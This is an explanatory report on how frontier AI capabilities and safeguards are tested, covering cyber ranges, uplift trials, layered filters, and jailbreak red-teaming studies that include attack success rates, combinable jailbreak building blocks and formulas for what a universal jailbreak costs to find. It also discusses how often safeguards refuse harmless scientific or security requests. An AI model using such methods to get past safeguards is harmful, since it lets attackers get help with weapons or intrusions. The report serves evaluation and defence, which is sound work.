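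METR released a broader set of tests that November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If the longest tasks actually take people half the estimated time, the model's time horizon would also be about half as long.

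METR also added tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

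OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates on the company's own research work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula converts these percentages into approximate horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the pattern resembles the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, where the 50% horizon also grew much faster than the 80% horizon.

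By this calculation, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on everyday research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that gaps like this are evidence that benchmarks, and the forecasts built on them, greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. He argues that offline tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

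His objection is strong for the automation of AI research, where much of the work is hard to grade. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker either gains access or doesn't. A model can therefore check its own progress, and AI has improved fastest when trained on tasks with checkable answers.

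### Simulated networks

In a cyber range, testers record how far a model gets through a whole attack, how long it takes and what it costs. Experts built AISI's ranges as sequences of steps that begin with initial access to the network. AISI notes that the ranges have lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts.

"The Last Ones" is an AISI range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

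It is tempting to conclude that the model's success rate doubled during development, but ten runs are too few to establish that. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true success rate, and it works better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, and z is 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

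For 3 successes in 10, this gives about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. This overlap doesn't prove that the checkpoints were equally capable, but a direct comparison is no more conclusive. If both had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly between them about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

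OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

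Zero Energy simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The simulation has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. A model started without login credentials for the company's network and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

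GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
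|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Later checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Small samples are much less of a problem here, because even the low end of the interval for the model's success rate is about three in four.

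It is less clear whether the models could do the same to a real company. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a customer could get from the released versions. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond. AISI also switched off one Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting past the outer defences.

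The NCSC's Peter Haigh concluded that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A 15-hour intrusion gives such a team a fair amount of time to notice. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Many of these networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

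Another approach is to test models on real software and hardware. Irregular, a testing company that works with several developers, does this in its FrontierCyber tests, which have no planted flaws or predefined routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Astra still left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Using real products makes the findings more convincing, but testers cannot know in advance whether a given challenge has a solution.

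### Expert judgment

Some abilities are too open-ended for a program to score. Specialists can work with a model for days, follow up on promising attempts and judge how close an unfinished result came to success. OpenAI combined such assessments with automated tests when it decided that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

Experts can also spot results that look better than they are. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest where volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checking showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The contest's maintainer reviewed the models' ideas and estimated that about 70% could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

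Specialists' judgments are hard to repeat. If one group tests a model in March and another tests its successor in September, a different verdict may be due to the change in testers as much as the change in model. Hiring specialists to assess every checkpoint also costs too much, and they may overlook a method they would not have thought of themselves.

### Trials with people

For misuse, the most direct measure is uplift. In a controlled trial, researchers assign some participants to use a model and others to work without one, then compare how many succeed.

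In AISI's virus-recovery study, access to a frontier model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 10% of the people with only the internet had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 34% with a model, not 47%. The improvement is substantial even at the low end of the interval.

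In the randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with access to models from mid-2025 completed the multistage procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without.

This is good evidence that those models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects. The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, so the results are compatible with models nearly doubling the completion rate. Because almost everyone failed, the trial also provides little evidence about people who were already close to succeeding, such as those with some laboratory training.

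The models in the trial are also more than a year of development behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI treats as High in biology. Newer models may give clearer instructions or detect more of a novice's mistakes, but novices may still lack the manual skill that written advice can't supply. Finding out would require a new trial, but recruiting and supervising participants takes so long that its results would probably also describe an older generation of models.

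### Why a score is a minimum

A score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may have failed because of a poor harness (the software around it), too small a computing budget or a deliberate choice to hold back. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger computing budget or human guidance could each have improved the Astra models' results on Zero Energy.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten runs 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would very probably succeed, even though a tester who saw only the ten failures may conclude that the model can't do the task.

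A score establishes a model's minimum ability only on the task as the testers set it. A model that has seen the answers in training will score above its real ability, and a simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than the same network with them. Zero Energy shows that the Astra models can do at least what they did in that simulation, but it does not establish a minimum for what they would achieve against a bank.

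### What saturation does to threshold decisions

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Hacking tests have saturated quickly. By late 2025, Armadin had concluded that public cybersecurity benchmarks were useless, after its own agents surpassed all of them within four weeks.

Saturation also affects more specialised measures. Some researchers estimate the length of the longest task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters because monitors often rely on reading that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place this length between eight minutes and an hour, because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. The median forecast based on data up to April 2026 was that these horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

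A developer most needs a dangerous-capability test to show that a model is still below a threshold. The test can show this only if the model fails tasks that are easier than causing the harm in question. Once the model passes every task, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is incapable. The developer must then either treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold or show that the test was easier than the threshold requires.

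OpenAI took the cautious course with Astra in August 2026, when it had only preliminary results. Under the alternative, a developer has a reason to dismiss each test as too easy once its model passes it.

Harder tests help, but they take time to build. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.4 in the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. Testers therefore have to aim well beyond the best current model, but a test that is far too hard gives no warning until shortly before models begin to pass it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, for example, which gave little sign that OpenAI's next flagship would succeed every time.

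Harder tasks also don't establish where a threshold lies. GPT-6 Astra still failed Irregular's hardest challenges, but OpenAI had already judged the model Critical on other evidence. Scores on tests for different levels can also move in opposite directions. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor on biology tests for the High level but slightly better overall on those for the Critical level. Once a model is above High, its results on the harder tests matter more for the next decision.

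Time and cost can remain informative after the success rate reaches its maximum. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one did so at 61% lower cost and in 64% less time. Time and cost matter for misuse because they help determine how many attacks someone could carry out.

METR's training contest used another measure without a fixed maximum, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate of the work involved.

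## How are safeguards tested?

Testers measure a model's ability with its safeguards off. To test the safeguards, they turn them back on and try to get the help the safeguards are meant to block. If they don't try hard enough, the safeguards look stronger than they are, just as weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

### The layers a request meets

Suppose a user asks a model to help break into a company's network. The first safeguard is the model's training, which should lead it to refuse.

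Filters are the next layer. Most are smaller AI models that read the user's request, the main model's reply or both, and stop the exchange if they classify it as harmful. Others read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation filters for hacking.

A developer can also review accounts, often after the model has answered. This is too late to stop the answer, but it can reveal a pattern across conversations that look harmless individually, and the developer can then close the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

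Those percentages measure agreement with another automated system, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower the score. Even a 1% false-positive rate can also make most flags wrong when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations will produce about 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

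The last layer is restricted access, which limits who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and hacking. Testing Fable therefore doesn't show what someone with a stolen Mythos account could get.

### Why testing one layer is not enough

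Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in a test, and a filter catches 98% of them. If the two layers fail independently, 0.2% of requests get through both. If the filter misses only requests that the model also answers, 2% get through. If the layers never fail on the same request, nothing gets through. Separate tests of each layer can't distinguish these cases, and attackers will look for the requests on which both layers fail.

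*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for some of Anthropic's filters. One was a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether an exchange is harmful. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

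Testing all the layers together avoids this problem but makes it hard to tell which layer was responsible for the result. If the filters catch nearly everything, testers learn little about the model's own refusals. Those refusals would be the main protection left if someone stole the model and ran it without filters.

### Attack success rates and longer conversations

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to repeat. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its fixes still work. But developers have had a chance to prepare for these attacks, so the result is a poor guide to how well the safeguards will resist new ones.

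A single rate also doesn't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests. If each of ten attempts independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. But if a request that failed once always failed, repeating it ten times would be no better than trying it once.

Many tests consist of one prompt and one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. One of its main recommendations is to test whole conversations. A model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (Anthropic, quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

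According to Business Standard, Anthropic tests its models by having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, which is a much stricter standard than testing with a single prompt. A model that responds well to 98% of messages would fail about 10% of five-message conversations, even if the later messages were no harder than the first.

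Simulated conversations still need a judge, usually another AI model. Anthropic warns that these judges may miss harmful content, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. For instance, a judge might mark a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains the harmful information. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the judges' ratings against those of human experts.

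Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4.

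The models also ranked differently on the two tests. Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to attack with single prompts, but attackers succeeded 11% to 16% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worse than Claude on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%. Since the rates for all three Nova models fell in conversations, the tests probably differed in more than length. Even so, a buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores could choose a model that is easier to attack in conversations.

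Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Attackers succeeded in 88% of conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was off, and turning it on cut that rate by more than 40 percentage points. An attack success rate is therefore informative only if the tester reports the settings, the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

### Harmless requests that safeguards refuse

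Testers also count how often safeguards block harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

Anthropic argues that a flat refusal is rarely the right response in areas such as biology and hacking. A model should explain how to defend a network, for example, while withholding instructions for attacking one. A refusal can also do harm. If someone in crisis asks about suicide, a model that refuses scores well on a test that counts refusals but fails to direct that person towards help.

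It isn't always clear which requests are harmless. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company's systems refused to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. It has widened its restrictions on such research for newer models because it can no longer assure the public that they are too weak to help a skilled user do dangerous work. When a developer widens its restrictions, it counts some refusals as correct that it would once have counted as mistakes, even though they still leave scientists without an answer.

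### Robustness, refusals and computing cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version, in which one filter checked the user's request and another checked the model's reply as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, so the company can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

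Any such filter scores each exchange and blocks those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. A larger classifier can block more attacks and fewer harmless requests, but it costs more to run. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues considered both the refusals and the added expense an obstacle to wider use.

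The successor system makes three changes. First, a single "exchange classifier" evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it. Second, a filter that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more. Third, a linear probe replaces the first filter. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers that the main model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

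Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack each version by looking for one technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, for more than five of the questions, it produced an answer that scored at least half as high for harmful detail as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (baseline = 100) |
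|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters (baseline) | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Computing costs fell sharply. The fall in refusals is harder to interpret because its size depends on the starting point. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% from 2025 and about a third lower than the baseline in the table. The version just before the final system refused fewer requests than the final system did.

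An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show whose requests are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and all the refusals were in that 1%, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biology requests.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests because the counts are small. If the baseline and final systems were equally vulnerable, and each attempt had the same chance of success, results at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payment structure between rounds. The final system may well be more robust, but the evidence that it costs less is much stronger.

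### Expert hours and bounties

The time red-teamers take to get past a safeguard reflects the effort an attacker would need more closely than a success rate does. Four techniques worked on all eight questions against the baseline, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one technique worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a technique that worked on all eight. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

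That 30-hour figure counts only the time the successful person spent. The whole group spent 1,736 hours per jailbreak found, 58 times as much. The smaller number is more relevant to the danger from one talented attacker, and the larger one to how often an average participant succeeds. A report that gives only "hours to a jailbreak" could mean either.

A bounty gives many people with different ideas a reason to keep trying. If nobody claims it, someone who didn't take part may still be able to find the jailbreak. No participant found a technique that worked on all eight questions against the version with two filters, one that uses little compute and one that uses more. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

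"Universal" also has no fixed meaning. The 2025 definition required a technique to work on a majority of the questions in a field, while the later hour counts refer to techniques that worked on all eight questions. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

A developer's own red-teaming can't easily show how its safeguards compare with a competitor's, because the attackers, questions and definitions differ. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from four companies.

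The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They then tested all 1,500 in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

Each field had 72 harmful requests. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists had reviewed these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. An AI judge scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks.

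To save money, the researchers tested the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and field. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of another 24. Those that passed both stages were tested on the full set of 72 and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost per random find |
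|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

These totals count combinations that were universal in at least one field. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations chosen by the expert red-teamer worked, compared with 6% of the random ones, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model. The chosen combinations mostly exposed the same weak points as the random ones, since both succeeded most often in the same fields.

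The large difference between the two pairs of models is unlikely to come from their reasoning settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning in the first stage, while Grok and Gemini used their highest setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have favoured Grok and Gemini. Anthropic may have had an advantage because FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic could learn from the results.

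No random combination was universal in biology for any of the four models. This could reflect the effort companies have put into biological safeguards, but the judge's errors may also have contributed. People who checked 600 answers by hand found that the judge had missed a third of the genuine successes in biology, compared with 24% overall. If it missed a third of successes for every combination, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The miss rate must vary somewhat between combinations, because ten of the expert's combinations did reach the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The true number of biology jailbreaks could still be higher than reported.

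The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so there is little doubt that Grok and Gemini had serious weaknesses. Less is known about how well it detects successes against the stronger models. The hand-checked sample included older Claude and GPT models, but none of their answers was a genuine success, so it could not be used to measure how often the judge misses successes against them.

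FAR.AI uses these attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help in the five fields when someone uses a known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested. FAR.AI does not present meeting the standard as proof of security. A company whose model fails could improve by adopting defences that its competitors use and have described publicly. The standard matters beyond that company's own customers because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

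### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 in the table are what FAR.AI spent on each random search, divided by the number of jailbreaks the search found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries the combinations in random order and stops at the first one that works.

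This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on enough requests to reach 103 in total, and stops at the first one that proves universal. The larger sample is needed to distinguish a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

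Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of combinations that pass the first test. N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations are all distinct, and rises if they are variations on one idea, because an attacker may then search longer before finding any of them.

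Suppose a pool of 1,000 combinations contains 20 distinct universal jailbreaks, a tenth of the pool survives the first test, and each attempt costs 10 cents. The attacker goes through about 50 combinations, with an average of 17.5 attempts on each. The expected cost is 17.5 × 50 × $0.10, or about $88.

With FAR.AI's data, the formula gives $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field, with biology excluded. Without the quick first test, the estimates rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

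The formula fails when a search finds nothing, because W is then zero and the cost becomes infinite. That would mean no universal jailbreak exists, which 1,000 failures can't establish. Just as ten failed runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, n failed draws are consistent with a share of universal jailbreaks as high as the p at which (1 − p)^n is 5%, or about 3/n for large n. After 1,000 failures, the share could still be as high as 0.3%, or one in 333. In a space of more than 100 million combinations, that would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

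FAR.AI therefore replaces W with 3, the largest number of successes reasonably compatible with finding none. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 for each field at 95% confidence. There is no upper bound, since the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. A search twice as large that also found nothing would roughly double the lower bound, even if the safeguards had not changed. Claude Fable 5 has the same bound in every field as Grok 4.5 has in biology, but their safeguards may not be equally strong.

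The bound also applies only to someone who searches in this way. An attacker with better ideas could spend far less, while one without FAR.AI's software would have to build or buy something similar. The formula includes only the price of using the model, not labour or the cost of replacing accounts the developer closes. If a company halved its prices, the measured cost of jailbreaking its model would also halve, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

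### What FAR.AI left out

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to search for something that works. FAR.AI sent each model a single message, sometimes with a follow-up written in advance. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods for later versions because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist low-effort, ready-made attacks, but little evidence of how they would fare against a skilled attacker who adapts.

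The study also didn't give the models tools or check whether their answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that one technique cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks might therefore have produced detailed but wrong instructions. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it as a safeguard.

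## Do safeguards keep pace, within one model's development and from one model to the next?

Safeguards have to keep up on two time scales. In the weeks before a release, testers look for ways past a model's safeguards, and the developer tries to close them. Over months, each new model can do more, so safeguards that were good enough for the last one may not be good enough for the next. A developer can succeed on one scale and fail on the other. For example, it could fix every weakness testers report and still find that each new model starts out easier to attack than the one before.

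### Finding and fixing a weakness in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, illustrates the short cycle. Before release, OpenAI gave AISI a near-final version and a set of malicious hacking requests. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and that it succeeded on every request in the set, including in longer tasks where the model used tools over several turns.

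OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could have checked them by repeating its attack, but the version it received had a configuration fault, so it could not verify that the final safeguards worked. They may well have worked, but the public has only OpenAI's own assessment of them.

Other outside red-teamers also attacked GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, and OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from their work. This is reassuring, but it doesn't cover AISI's attacks, and OpenAI had used the other testers' findings to adjust the safeguards before this check.

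A more informative test would be to give the same experts the final version and time how long they take to find another jailbreak. If they took 60 hours instead of six, OpenAI would have made the whole system harder to attack. If they took six again, OpenAI would only have fixed the jailbreak they had already found.

Evaluators can also estimate the total number of weaknesses by comparing the findings of independent teams, with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one team finds 10 weaknesses, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which the teams have found 14. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest weaknesses first.

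The outcome of GPT-5.5's biology tests is better documented. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but in these tests a separate classifier made up for this by identifying the most serious jailbreaks. The final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified.

The hacking result matters more because GPT-5.5 was also better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.4 never completed it. An attacker who spends six hours on a universal jailbreak can keep using it until OpenAI notices, so the effort per attack falls with each use.

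### The cycle continues after release

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can keep fixing weaknesses after release. When it released Astra, OpenAI promised a round-the-clock programme to investigate and address new jailbreaks. How well this protects the public depends on how often people find new jailbreaks and how long each one keeps working.

If people find new universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per day, and each one works for F days, the share of time in which at least one works is:

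1 − e^(−rF)

If someone finds a new jailbreak every 30 days and the developer takes five days to fix each one, a jailbreak is available about 15% of the time. If each fix takes one day, this falls to about 3%. A developer can therefore improve protection considerably by responding faster, even if its safeguards are no harder to beat. But F is measured from when someone finds the jailbreak, not from when the developer learns of it, and criminals have a strong incentive not to report the jailbreaks they find.

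Safeguards can also become looser after release. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It could do this without reducing safety by distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. But if it simply blocks less, launch test results will overstate how well the model is protected a few months later.

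Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can't update copies that people already have, and users can cheaply remove the model's refusals or switch off its filters. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models, but that further training might undo it.

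### GPT-6.2 Astra started out easier to jailbreak

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In early tests, both were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

GPT-6.2 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure. OpenAI tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi reads the overall results as a moderate gain, but notes that Irregular's tests did not show one.

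OpenAI's adjustment also affects security work that the company permits. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for such work, including some legitimate research into software flaws.

A made-up example shows why a fix of this kind leads to more refusals of harmless requests when a model has become worse at recognising harmful ones. Suppose a safeguard scores every request for how harmful it looks and refuses those above a cut-off. Scores for harmless requests and for jailbreak attempts each follow a bell curve, and the average jailbreak attempt scores 2.93 standard deviations higher than the average harmless request. A cut-off that refuses 5% of harmless requests then stops 90% of jailbreak attempts.

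If the distance between the averages shrinks to 2.5 in the next model, the safeguard will stop only 80% of attempts with the same cut-off. The developer can restore the earlier attack success rate by lowering the cut-off until the safeguard stops 90% again, but the model will then refuse 11% of harmless requests instead of 5%.

By contrast, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, when tested on challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. In the example, the averages would have moved further apart.

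It isn't clear how much jailbreak resistance GPT-6.2 Astra recovered. OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes, mentions "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and the adjustment but gives no figures. He calls the problem "partly mitigated". To measure the recovery, OpenAI would need to run the same attacks on GPT-6 Astra, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the released version. For example, if attacks succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 20% on the early version and 11% on the released version, the adjustment would have recovered three quarters of the loss.

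OpenAI deserves credit for testing GPT-6.2 Astra against its predecessor and reporting a result that made the new model look worse. Without that comparison, OpenAI could have assumed that Astra was as resistant as the older model and released it on that basis.

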